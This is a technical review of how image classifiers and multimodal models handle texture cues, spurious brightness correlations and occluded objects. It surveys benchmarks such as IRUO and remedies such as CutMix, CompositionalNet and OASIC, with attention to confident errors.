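Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture indicate different objects. One image combined the outline of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and none of its top three guesses was a kind of cat. This is a confident error if the threshold is 50% but not if it is 90%.

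Researchers made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, from 16 kinds of object and showed them to people and four networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1% of the time. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Training on ImageNet does little to make a network use shape instead of texture. If fur alone separates the cats from the elephants in the training set, a network can reduce its cross-entropy without using their outlines. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that see only patches nine pixels across, and cannot relate one patch to another, but still put the correct class among their top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 does so for 92.9%. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures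 repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless, its share of shape choices rose to 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture together recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Later work disputes how well the original figures measure reliance on texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the hybrid pictures were hard to recognise at all. When networks could answer with any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The usual score hides this because it is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues made a cleaner set of 6,000 pictures, each showing only a shape or only a texture. On these, a standard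 ResNet-50 had almost no preference, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the older images.

Another problem with the hybrid pictures is that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of unmodified networks about as much as retraining on repainted pictures did.

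In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one kind of evidence at a time, rather than putting different kinds in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% when the researchers cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys the overall outline. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up parts such as wheels and ears, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape.

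The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in the pictures, while the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% may therefore come from how much each treatment removed. This does not affect the gap between people and networks, since both saw the same pictures.

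Newer networks do better on most of these tests. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy under the fine shuffling, and a more recent design, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. Kim and colleagues found a clear preference for shape in two families of large models: OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures without labels. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated an infant's developing sight by using training pictures that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clear. This raised the shape share on the original cue-conflict images from 0.34 to 0.90. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks still mostly classified a new set of hybrids by texture, while networks that also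 had guidance from language during training relied more on shape.

Whichever account is right, the network can label most of its training pictures from small local details. A fence in front of a bus leaves most of the bodywork visible but cuts the windows and wheels into pieces, much as the fine shuffling does. A lorry's tarpaulin hanging over the bus's side could add another object's texture, as the elephant skin did. These comparisons are only suggestive, because shuffled tiles and elephant-skinned cats are stranger than anything on a road.

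### Brightness as a clue to the class

A classifier can learn to treat lightness as evidence for a class if the two are linked in its training pictures. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, deliberately created such a link. They adjusted 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles from COCO to a common distribution of lightness, then made two versions of the collection. In the linked version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter, so lightness carried no information about the class.

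The table gives the area under the ROC curve for networks trained on each version and tested on all three. This area is the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen vehicle picture as more vehicle-like than a randomly chosen animal picture. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training pictures | Tested on linked | Tested on balanced | Tested on unaltered lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness linked to class | 96.8% | 64.3% | 87.0% |
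| Balanced | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Unaltered lightness | 87.5% | 87.7% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row had the best score as long as the link between lightness and class held. They lost about ten points on pictures with unaltered lightness, where the clue was missing, and more than thirty on the balanced pictures, a quarter of which had the lightness of the wrong class. The blank wall and the shipping container in the toy model showed the same difference between missing and misleading evidence. The scores of the networks in the other two rows hardly changed, so darkening and lightening did little damage by themselves, and the first group's losses came from what it had learned about lightness.

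These scores describe how well a network ranks pictures and do not reveal how many errors had high confidence. A small extension of the toy model shows how they could. Suppose the training set contains buses photographed by day and lorries photographed at night. Let d be +1 in daylight and −1 in the dark, and suppose training arrives at the score

$$s = 2(a - b) + 2d$$

where a is the strength of the side windows and b that of the cargo box, as before. Every training picture gets the right label with 0.98 confidence. Buses in other conditions fare differently.

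| Picture of a bus | Score s | Label and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| In the open, by day | 4 | Bus, 0.98 |
| In the open, in the dark | 0 | Tie, 0.50 |
| Windows behind a blank wall, by day | 2 | Bus, 0.88 |
| Windows behind a blank wall, in the dark | −2 | Lorry, 0.88 |

When the wall hides the bus's features, only the light determines the label. In daylight, the light pushes the score towards the correct label, so a daylight test would miss the weakness. In the dark, the same wall produces an error with 0.88 confidence, although it adds nothing that looks like a lorry. Other weights fit the training pictures just as well, such as a score of (a − b) + 3d, which classifies even an unobstructed bus in the dark as a lorry with 0.88 confidence.

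Clark and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, putting a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. Networks trained on these pictures scored 92.3% when the watermark was still more common on dogs and 79.0% when it was equally common on both. An overlay, like lightness, can therefore become a clue that networks use to classify images.

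Heat maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on the label, are a common but unreliable way to find such a clue in a trained network. The five heat-map methods that Clark and colleagues tested marked the watermark strongly in every network, including those trained without watermarks and those trained on pictures where the watermark carried no information about the class. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area. Whether the network had learned to use the watermark as a clue, or had been trained with it equally often on both classes, explained at most 3%. A heat map that marks a shadow is therefore weak evidence that the shadow caused the label. Changing the shadow and running the network again is a better test.

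### The story of the tanks

*Machine learning and unintended consequences* retells a well-known artificial intelligence story about the same failure. In its version, researchers wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. They took 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, trained the network on half of each, and found that it labelled all the others correctly. The Pentagon then tried the network on its own photographs and found it no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather instead of the tanks.

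The details vary between versions. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* (2011), an essay that collects many of them, includes one in which the weather plays no part and the two rolls of film were developed differently. In another, printed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the tanks appear on the sunny day. *Detecting Tanks* notes that Dreyfus called the story a legend in a paper but dropped the word when he repeated the passage in a book the same year. He gave no source in the book.

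*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that the events in the tank story probably never happened. The story may have begun at a talk in Los Angeles that Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled attending about half a century earlier. The speaker showed a network that could tell a picture of a field with tanks from one of the same field without them. Fredkin remarked that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. In his account, the discovery described in the story was a suggestion from the audience, and there is no indication that anyone tested it.

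The mechanism is still plausible. The lightness experiment reproduced its main parts, since the networks learned brightness along with the object, did excellently on new pictures from the same source, and did much worse when the link between brightness and object was broken. Holding back half of the tank photographs would not have exposed the problem, because that half had the same link between weather and tanks. The fall to pure chance is less typical. Clark and colleagues' networks still scored 64.3%, because lightness had been only a partial clue and they had also learned something about animals and vehicles. A network would drop to chance only if it had learned the weather and nothing about the tanks.

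### Searches for the worst case

Engineers can also search for failures directly, with a program that varies the lighting or occlusion until the output goes wrong. DeepXplore and DeepTest, two tools from the late 2010s, did this for networks that steer a car from camera images. DeepXplore changed the lighting or blocked out parts of a scene and looked for cases where several networks trained for the same task disagreed. DeepTest changed the brightness or added effects such as rain and fog, and looked for large changes in steering. Both tools found many failures, but these were not confident wrong labels, because a steering network outputs an angle instead of a class. Researchers later used similar searches on road-sign classifiers to look for cast shadows that would change the label.

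In *Understanding the Robustness of Vision Models and Humans to Occlusion-Based Corruptions*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Lu (2023) used two search methods to choose which parts of a picture to hide. Hiding fewer than 10% of the pixels was enough to make image classifiers misclassify the picture, even though the search only removed content and added no misleading object. A hedge that covers a tenth of a bus will usually hide less important parts than the search would choose.

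Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks on ImageNet photographs overlaid with fixed patterns of translucent geometric shapes, rather than searching for a separate pattern for each picture. Their success rate is the share of pictures that a network labelled correctly without the overlay and wrongly with it. With the most damaging pattern for each network, the success rate was above 99% for a standard ResNet-50 and 26.6% for the largest version of DINOv2, the most resistant network. Random changes of brightness did far less harm, with success rates of 10.0% and 3.8% for the same two networks.

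People still classified pictures well under an overlay that had been among the most damaging to the networks. Six participants and the networks sorted pictures into the same ten classes. The table gives the percentage of pictures labelled correctly as the overlay became more opaque.

| | No overlay | 25% opaque | 38% opaque | 50% opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
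| Standard ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained with a similar overlay | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| DINOv2, medium size | 100% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

The figures for people rest on only 25 pictures at each level, so the small gap between people and the best networks is uncertain, but the collapse of the standard ResNet-50 is clear. The third row shows that training can prevent most of this collapse without changing the architecture, which agrees with what Paiton and colleagues found about boundary distance. The protection carried over to patterns with new shapes and sizes but weakened when the colours were new.

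Among the 36 networks, larger ones resisted the alterations better. Having ten times as many parameters was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the alterations' success rate, averaged over all the kinds in the study. Having ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of about 3 points, most of which disappeared once the researchers accounted for larger networks usually getting more data.

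A success rate from these tests is easy to misread as a rate of failure in ordinary use. Suppose that a fraction q of all the shadows that could fall on a sign would change its label. A program that tries N of them at random finds at least one harmful shadow with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

If only one shadow in 1,000 is harmful and the program tries 5,000 per sign, it succeeds on more than 99% of signs. A program that uses the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones can succeed with far fewer tries. A high success rate therefore means that a harmful shadow exists for nearly every sign, but it doesn't measure how often the sun casts one. The success rates for fixed overlays don't measure how often errors occur on real roads either, because they are averages over thousands of ordinary photographs covered with grids of coloured polygons, which drivers don't encounter. The rates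 also count all wrong labels equally, whether the network's confidence was 99% or 20%.

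## Experiments with partly hidden objects

In 2024, Kassaw and colleagues released a collection called Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO), which they used to measure the effect of ordinary coverings rather than ones chosen to do the most harm. They published the final version in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in March 2026.

IRUO contains about 88,000 pictures of 23 kinds of object, including cats, fish, parrots and aeroplanes. The pictures are cropped from videos, and the occlusion in them is real. The three levels of occlusion (none, up to half, and more than half) come from the video collection. Kassaw and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, trained them further on unhidden objects only, and tested them at all three levels. No object appears in both the training and the test pictures.

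### People and networks on the same pictures

Twenty people also took the test. Each spent about an hour labelling 200 pictures from a set of 552, which had eight pictures of every class at every level. The researchers excluded blurred and very small pictures from this set to separate the effect of covering from other difficulties. Participants answered questions that began broadly, such as whether the picture showed an animal, so they did not have to remember all 23 labels. The averages leave out two participants who did much worse than others on the same pictures.

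| | Unhidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% |

ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers, which cut a picture into small patches. They then use an operation called attention to calculate how much each patch should use information from the others. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of pictures.

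People lost 14.7 points between the first column and the last, and Swin-B lost 16.8. Much of Swin-B's drop therefore probably comes from information that the covering removed. People only approximate the best possible classifier, so the unavoidable error rate may be lower than their 20% on heavily hidden objects. Unfamiliar categories do not seem to have lowered people's scores, since the gap between people and Swin-B hardly changed when the researchers merged similar classes, such as bird, parrot and poultry.

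The gap is 2.8 points on heavily hidden objects. Each figure in the table is based on 184 pictures, so chance could easily move it by three points, and the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Even with similar averages, Swin-B may fail on pictures that most people find easy.

### Whether all networks decline at the same rate

Kassaw and colleagues conclude that every network loses accuracy at about the same rate as more of the object is hidden. If so, the network that does best on unhidden objects will also do best on partly hidden ones, and no design has an advantage under occlusion. The loss of only 6.0 points in the ViT-B row appears to contradict this.

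Results on the full test set of about 26,000 pictures support the researchers. ViT-B scored 80.0%, 65.9% and 47.7% on that set, a loss of 32.3 points. All 14 combinations of network and training method lost between 28.8 and 34.6 points. ViT-B's scores stayed flat in the smaller set mainly because it scored 12.6 points lower on unhidden objects there than on the full set. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large with 184 pictures, but whatever the cause, the flat scores are poor evidence that ViT-B resists occlusion.

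The rates differ more when expressed as shares of each network's starting accuracy. On the full set, Swin-B with Mixup, which started with higher accuracy, kept 67% of it on heavily hidden objects, while ResNet-50 kept 59%.

For Swin-B and ResNet-50, losses on the full set were about twice those in the table. The full set includes the blurred and tiny pictures that the human test left out, and heavily hidden objects may often be small or blurred too. Blur and small size may therefore cause some of the drop that a benchmark attributes to occlusion.

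### Artificial coverings compared with real ones

Kassaw and colleagues also artificially covered unobstructed objects with white, black, noisy or zebra-patterned boxes and with pasted objects. The table shows accuracy on the full test set when more than half the object was hidden, next to accuracy on unobstructed objects.

| | Unhidden | Real covering | White box | Zebra-patterned box | Pasted object |
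|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4% | 59.7% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 57.4% | 72.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 54.7% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 with CutMix | 78.5% | 48.0% | 52.7% | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 47.7% | 31.7% | 15.6% | 35.4% |
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 32.1% | 43.6% | 24.9% | 43.7% |

The researchers tested whether networks rank in the same order under artificial coverings as under real ones. They used a statistical test to reject the hypothesis that each kind of covering produces a random ranking, and concluded that artificial coverings are a reasonable substitute for comparing networks. This test is easy to pass, since rankings can differ considerably and still agree more than random ones would. Swin-B ranked near the top under almost every covering, but ViT-B ranked eighth of 14 when real coverings hid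 up to half of the object, and last under all five artificial kinds.

Artificial coverings are less useful for predicting how much accuracy a network will lose. When they hid up to half of the object, Swin-B with Mixup lost between 1.2 and 3.1 points, compared with 13.4 points under real coverings. The artificially covered pictures were originally clear, unobstructed views of objects. Real coverings often occur in crowded scenes, and the crop may show another animal in front of the one to be labelled.

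The zebra pattern lowered some networks' accuracy especially sharply. When boxes hid more than half of the object, DeiT-B was half as accurate with zebra-patterned boxes as with white ones. "Zebra" is one of the 23 classes, so the pattern may have hidden evidence for the right label while adding evidence for a wrong one, like the shipping container in the toy model. Counting how often the networks answered "zebra", and recording their confidence, would test this explanation in a way that accuracy alone cannot.

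### Fences, leaves, rain and snow

Solid and scattered coverings that hide the same share of an object can have very different effects. Kassaw and colleagues compared solid grey boxes with grey lines and grids, hiding up to 90% of the object. At the higher levels, Swin-B did nearly as well as people when boxes hid the object, but fell well behind them when lines did. At the highest level, the researchers report a difference of about nine percentage points between boxes and the two line patterns.

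They then varied the size of the pieces, using repeating patterns of grey squares between one and 16 pixels wide. People outperformed Swin-B by more when the squares were four pixels wide or smaller, and the gap nearly closed at 16 pixels. In each of these two experiments, five people labelled 50 pictures each, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

Swin-B's patch size may explain this, because the network first cuts a picture into patches four pixels wide. A large grey square covers whole patches, which the network can largely ignore, but one-pixel squares put some grey into almost every patch. The researchers' maps of attention in ViT-B, a similar network, fit this explanation. When the squares were large, attention stayed on the visible parts of the object, and it weakened as the squares shrank.

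Networks without patches also have this weakness. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested CLIP, a type of model that represents pictures and captions in one shared feature space. CLIP can classify a picture without training on labelled examples, by finding the class name closest to it in that space. The researchers covered pictures of 18 kinds of military vehicle with grey bars, a solid area advancing from one side, or small streaks and dots that imitated rain and snow. At about 80% coverage, one of the larger models lost 21.6 points of accuracy behind bars and 60.2 points behind rain.

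They also compared a convolutional version of CLIP with a transformer of similar size. Both labelled 34.8% of the uncovered pictures correctly. Averaged over all degrees of snow, the transformer kept 60.0% of its accuracy and the convolutional network only 38.2%. When a solid advancing area covered the pictures instead, the transformer kept 74.8% and the convolutional network 72.2%. Contaminated patches can therefore explain only part of the loss. Small scattered pieces also create false edges everywhere, which could disturb any network that relies on local detail.

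Training only a new final layer of one CLIP model on uncovered vehicles raised its accuracy on uncovered pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%, but barely improved its accuracy in snow. The model kept 54.0% of its accuracy in snow before the training and 36.0% after it. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the training and 32% after it.

In *Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw (2025) adds a small set of learned inputs in front of a transformer's patches to filter out scattered coverings. The modified transformers were more accurate on such pictures than the unmodified ones and needed little extra computation.

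### The colour of the covering

Black or grey bars stand out from most scenes, whereas a branch may be similar in colour to the bird behind it. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered 80 objects with horizontal bars that were black, a main colour of the object, or a main colour of the scene. The bars were in the same positions in each version.

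The study includes results from 165 people, who saw a covered picture for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and had to decide whether both showed the same kind of object. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 93.0% without bars, 87.4% with black bars, 87.1% with object-coloured bars and 85.5% with scene-coloured bars. Among the three bar colours, only the 1.9-point difference between black and scene-coloured bars was statistically significant.

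The older convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern, doing worst with black bars and best with scene-coloured ones, whether the bars ran horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Two of the three transformers, ViT and MaxViT, did worst with scene colours, as people did, although the effects were small. The third, Swin, followed the same pattern as the convolutional networks.

King and colleagues suggest that the scene's colours help the older networks to classify the object. A green bar across a bird in a tree breaks up the bird but keeps the picture's colours roughly the same. Black bars may also do more damage because they add strong edges, which these networks could mistake for parts of an object. In either case, a test with black bars could overstate how much leaves would impair such a network's recognition and understate how much they would impair a person's.

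For some pictures, the choice of network mattered much more than the colour. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, labelled only 18 of the 80 objects correctly in every condition, while ViT-B labelled 71. The networks' accuracy figures are not directly comparable with the people's, because the networks had the much harder task of choosing among 1,000 classes.

### The wrong labels that networks choose

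A network must return a label even when the features that identify a dog are hidden. *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion* (Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong labels given by 27 people and 24 networks. Circles covered the photographs, leaving as little as 7% visible, and the people and networks chose among the same 16 categories. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second.

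The two main groups were vision-only networks, trained on pictures alone, and vision-language networks, trained first on pictures paired with text. Most vision-only networks lost accuracy steeply as the circles covered more of each photograph. Vision-language networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on heavily covered photographs.

Vision-language networks tended to confuse related things, such as dogs with bears or trucks with cars, as people did. But even the two vision-language networks closest to people agreed with them in their confusions only about half as much as people agreed with one another. Many vision-only networks instead favoured a few labels whatever the photograph showed, especially "clock" and "bottle". Tousi and colleagues point out that clocks and bottles have visual features resembling the circular masks.

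Language may not explain the advantage over people, because a vision-only network trained on more than 100 million pictures also outperformed them. The amount of training data could explain part of the advantage. The short viewing time probably also lowered the human scores.

The networks may have repeatedly answered "clock" because the circles supply positive evidence for a clock, in which case confidence could be high. Alternatively, the circles may leave only weak features, so that the networks' constants determine the label, as they did for entirely black images. Confidence would then usually be low. Tousi and colleagues report the networks' labels but not the probabilities, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

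### Multimodal models and missing evidence

Multimodal models answer questions about pictures in ordinary language. Unlike most classifiers, they can answer that a picture does not contain enough information. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight of these models give that answer when an object is hidden.

The researchers generated indoor scenes and placed a piece of furniture between the camera and a target. They asked whether the target was visible, where it stood, which of two objects was nearer and which was larger. Human reviewers removed questions about partly hidden targets if the visible part did not show enough to answer them. When less than 5% of the target remained in view, "cannot determine" was the correct answer to every question except the one about visibility.

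| | Correct when the picture held the answer | Said "cannot determine" when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |

GPT-5.4 declined unanswerable questions slightly less often than random choice would have. GPT-4o declined most often but was also the least accurate on answerable questions, which suggests it was cautious in general rather than good at detecting missing evidence. The models did well on the visibility questions. They could often report that an object was hidden and still answer a question about its position or size.

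Telling GPT-5-mini to check how much of the target it could see raised its rate of correct refusals from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Extra training worked better, substantially improving both scores for hidden objects on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When a model answers a question it should have refused, the mistake resembles a confident error because the user sees no sign of doubt, but the answer alone does not show what probability the model assigned to it.

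Two other 2026 benchmarks study related failures. One, *MissingBench-Verified*, used photographs from which editors had removed an essential part of an object. No model recognised the absence in more than 75% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 44.1%. Some models often reported that the missing part was clearly visible. The pictures contain no occluder, so the errors seem to come from expectations about what an object normally has, similar to those that help people recognise a bus partly hidden behind a wall.

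*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) masked different areas in successive video frames, so that the frames together still contained all the information. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, while people retained 97% of their accuracy. Masking also multiplied the number of frames, and long inputs may be difficult for the models even without masking, so the drop cannot be attributed to occlusion alone.

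### Training with erased or pasted patches

The simplest remedy is to show the network covered objects during training. Cutout replaces a square of each training picture with a plain colour. CutMix fills the square with a piece of another picture and divides the label between the two classes in proportion to the area each picture occupies. Both methods should make the network less likely to depend on one distinctive part of an object, such as the row of windows on a bus.

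CutMix improved ResNeXt-50's accuracy on only some of IRUO's artificial coverings. When more than half of the object was hidden, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 48.4% behind zebra-patterned boxes and from 51.0% to 54.5% behind pasted objects, but fell from 54.7% to 52.7% behind white boxes. It also fell behind real coverings, from 49.6% to 48.0%, so someone who tested ResNeXt-50 only with pasted objects would have wrongly expected CutMix to help with real ones. On objects heavily hidden by real coverings, Mixup raised Swin-B's accuracy by 0.3 points and CutMix lowered it by 1.3.

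Deep Feature Augmentation applies a similar idea inside the network. It records how a covering changes an object's features and adds such changes to the features of other training pictures. On heavily hidden IRUO objects, it lowered ResNeXt-50's accuracy by 1.7 points. Kassaw and colleagues caution that they used different artificial coverings in training and testing, whereas the method's inventors used the same ones for both.

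King and colleagues coloured the erased patches to match each picture. They trained small networks on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on pictures with similarly coloured patches. A ResNet-18 scored 61.6% when trained without erased patches, 62.3% with black ones and 65.7% with colour-matched ones. A small transformer gained 2.3 points from matching colours. The test patches were the same type as the colour-matched ones used in training, and the experiment did not include real leaves or branches.

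### Networks that look for parts

A person can recognise a bus from its wheels and front while ignoring the wall in between. In *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) built this approach into the final stage of a classifier called CompositionalNet.

1. An ordinary convolutional network calculates a list of features at each position on a grid laid over the picture.
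2. The system compares each list with a dictionary of common patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable parts such as tyres.
3. For each class and viewpoint, a learned table gives the patterns to expect at each position.
4. A separate occluder model describes patterns that occur in pictures without any of the objects.
5. At each position, the system uses whichever model explains the features better, and then adds up the results.

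In simplified form, the score for class y is

$$s_y = \sum_p \max(E_{y,p},\, O_p)$$

where p runs over the positions, E measures how well class y explains the features there, and O measures how well the occluder model does. O is the same for every class. If a wall covers one position and the occluder model explains it best, that position adds the same amount to "bus" and "lorry" and has no effect on which wins.

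This protection can fail. For example, a shipping container may look like the cargo box that the "lorry" table predicts at that position. E for "lorry" could then exceed O, and the container would count as evidence for a lorry.

Kortylewski and colleagues tested the design on artificially covered vehicles and on real photographs of partly hidden vehicles from COCO. They report that it outperformed standard networks by a large margin, even when its training included no covered objects. Standard networks still did much worse on covered vehicles after training with artificially covered examples. A longer version of *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also reports the advantage with three underlying networks, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt.

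CompositionalNet came last of the 14 combinations on IRUO's real coverings. It scored 32.1% on heavily hidden objects, compared with 43.0% for VGG-16, an older standard network. Kassaw and colleagues suspect that the cause was IRUO's greater variety of scenes and classes, since the earlier tests used only vehicles. A table of expected positions may be much less useful for a cat, which can curl up or stretch out, than for a rigid vehicle whose wheels appear in predictable places.

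CompositionalNet was already 8.8 points behind VGG-16 on unhidden objects, and the gap grew by only 2.1 points when more than half of the object was hidden. Its poor performance on IRUO therefore comes mainly from difficulty classifying varied objects rather than from occlusion. A better network might still benefit from the same way of discounting occluders.

### Filling in or greying out the covering

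In *D-Feat Occlusions*, Mallick, Dong and colleagues (2025) help classifiers recognize partly hidden objects by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can fill in missing areas. One version of their method removes the occluder's pixels, fills the area using the generator and trains the classifier on the results. The other leaves the picture unchanged and adds the generator's internal features to the classifier's own. They report that diffusion features made both convolutional networks and transformers more robust on ImageNet pictures with simulated occluders and on a new collection with real ones.

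*Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) draws the hidden part of an object with help from a language model's description of it. CLIP recognised objects completed this way more accurately than those completed by earlier methods. However, an invented part could reinforce an early mistake. If the system wrongly guesses that a half-hidden vehicle is a lorry, it may paint a cargo box, and the classifier then receives a clear picture of a lorry. Testing for this would require comparing the classifier's confidence in wrong labels before and after completion.

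Video can supply real detail instead of invented detail, because a gap in the leaves may reveal different parts of an object at different moments. In *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026), CLIP failed on single images when occlusion exceeded 30%. With images reconstructed from the video, it made no errors until occlusion reached 90%. The test used one image from each of 300 sequences.

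*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) removes the covering without trying to restore what lies behind it. The system compares small areas of the picture with clean reference images, scores each pixel by how out of place it looks, and replaces high-scoring pixels with plain grey. It also averages the scores to estimate how much of the picture is covered, then selects one of several classifiers, each trained with grey patches up to a different maximum size.

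The grey patches help because both the appearance and the size of a covering affect accuracy. In the researchers' tests, foliage and rubble reduced accuracy more than grey shapes of the same size, and maps showed that the influential pixels often shifted from the car to the covering. Greying out the foliage removes this distraction. Choosing among classifiers then deals with the missing information, since each one did best when the amount of covering was close to the maximum it was trained on.

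Gijzen and colleagues tested OASIC on pictures of 196 models of car with cut-out foliage, smoke or rubble laid over them. They summarised accuracy across all amounts of covering as the area under a curve. This area was 18.5 points higher for OASIC than for a classifier trained on foliage-covered cars, and 23.7 points higher than for one trained on uncovered cars. OASIC became less reliable at finding the covering as more of the picture was covered. The chance that it scored a covered pixel above an uncovered one fell from 95.6% when foliage covered a fifth of the picture to 66.8% when it covered four fifths.

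The coverings were artificial and all the objects were cars, much as in the tests where CompositionalNet first succeeded. OASIC has not been tested on real scenes as varied as those in IRUO. A system could also use OASIC's estimate of how much is hidden to decline to label a picture, regardless of the classifier's confidence, but the experiments did not test this because they measured accuracy with a label for every picture.

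### Studies that recorded confidence

The main comparisons on IRUO, the tests of coloured bars and circular masks, the military vehicle study and OASIC all report accuracy, but not how confident the classifiers were in their wrong labels. For example, Swin-B with Mixup mislabelled about 23 of every 100 heavily hidden objects in the comparison with humans, but the published results do not show how many of those errors were confident.

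*Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) tested a training method's accuracy on ImageNet pictures with square patches covering up to 80% of their area. It also measured expected calibration error, but in a separate test.

*CAPTURe* (2025) recorded the confidence of Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, when it counted objects arranged in a pattern with some of them hidden. The model was generally less confident when its count was further from the correct number, but it made some large errors with high confidence when objects were hidden. This is only indirect evidence about labelling a hidden object, because counting hidden objects requires the model to continue a pattern.

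Experiments with detectors provide more direct measurements, but the results are mixed. *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems* (2022) added a wall to pictures of pedestrians, and the detector's confidence fell by an average of 0.132 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop is reasonable when part of the evidence is hidden, but the experiment measured confidence that a pedestrian was present, not confidence in a wrong label.

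He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, found that one detector's confidence barely responded to occlusion. In simulated scenes, a robot's camera looked for a named item, such as a can of soup, behind an increasing number of other food items. The simulator recorded exactly how many pixels of the target remained visible. With three items in front, the target was visible in every scene, and with 12 it was visible in 12% of them. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever object a user names, had an average confidence of 0.40 in both cases.

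The detector was finding similar objects nearby. With 12 items in front of the target, its confidence exceeded the 0.35 threshold in 92% of scenes, but in scenes where the target was heavily hidden, none of the confident boxes overlapped the target enough. If the robot needs one particular can, the detector has missed it, and the high score for a neighbouring can hides the miss. This error differs from calling a bus a lorry because the label may be correct for the object inside the box.

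Two other detectors, OWLv2 and SAM 3, became less confident as the target disappeared. OWLv2's average confidence fell from 0.12 to 0.04. But when the threshold was low enough to keep 95% of the views in which the target was visible, OWLv2 still reported the target in 95% of the scenes where it was most heavily hidden. A fall in average confidence therefore does not guarantee that a practical threshold will catch the errors.

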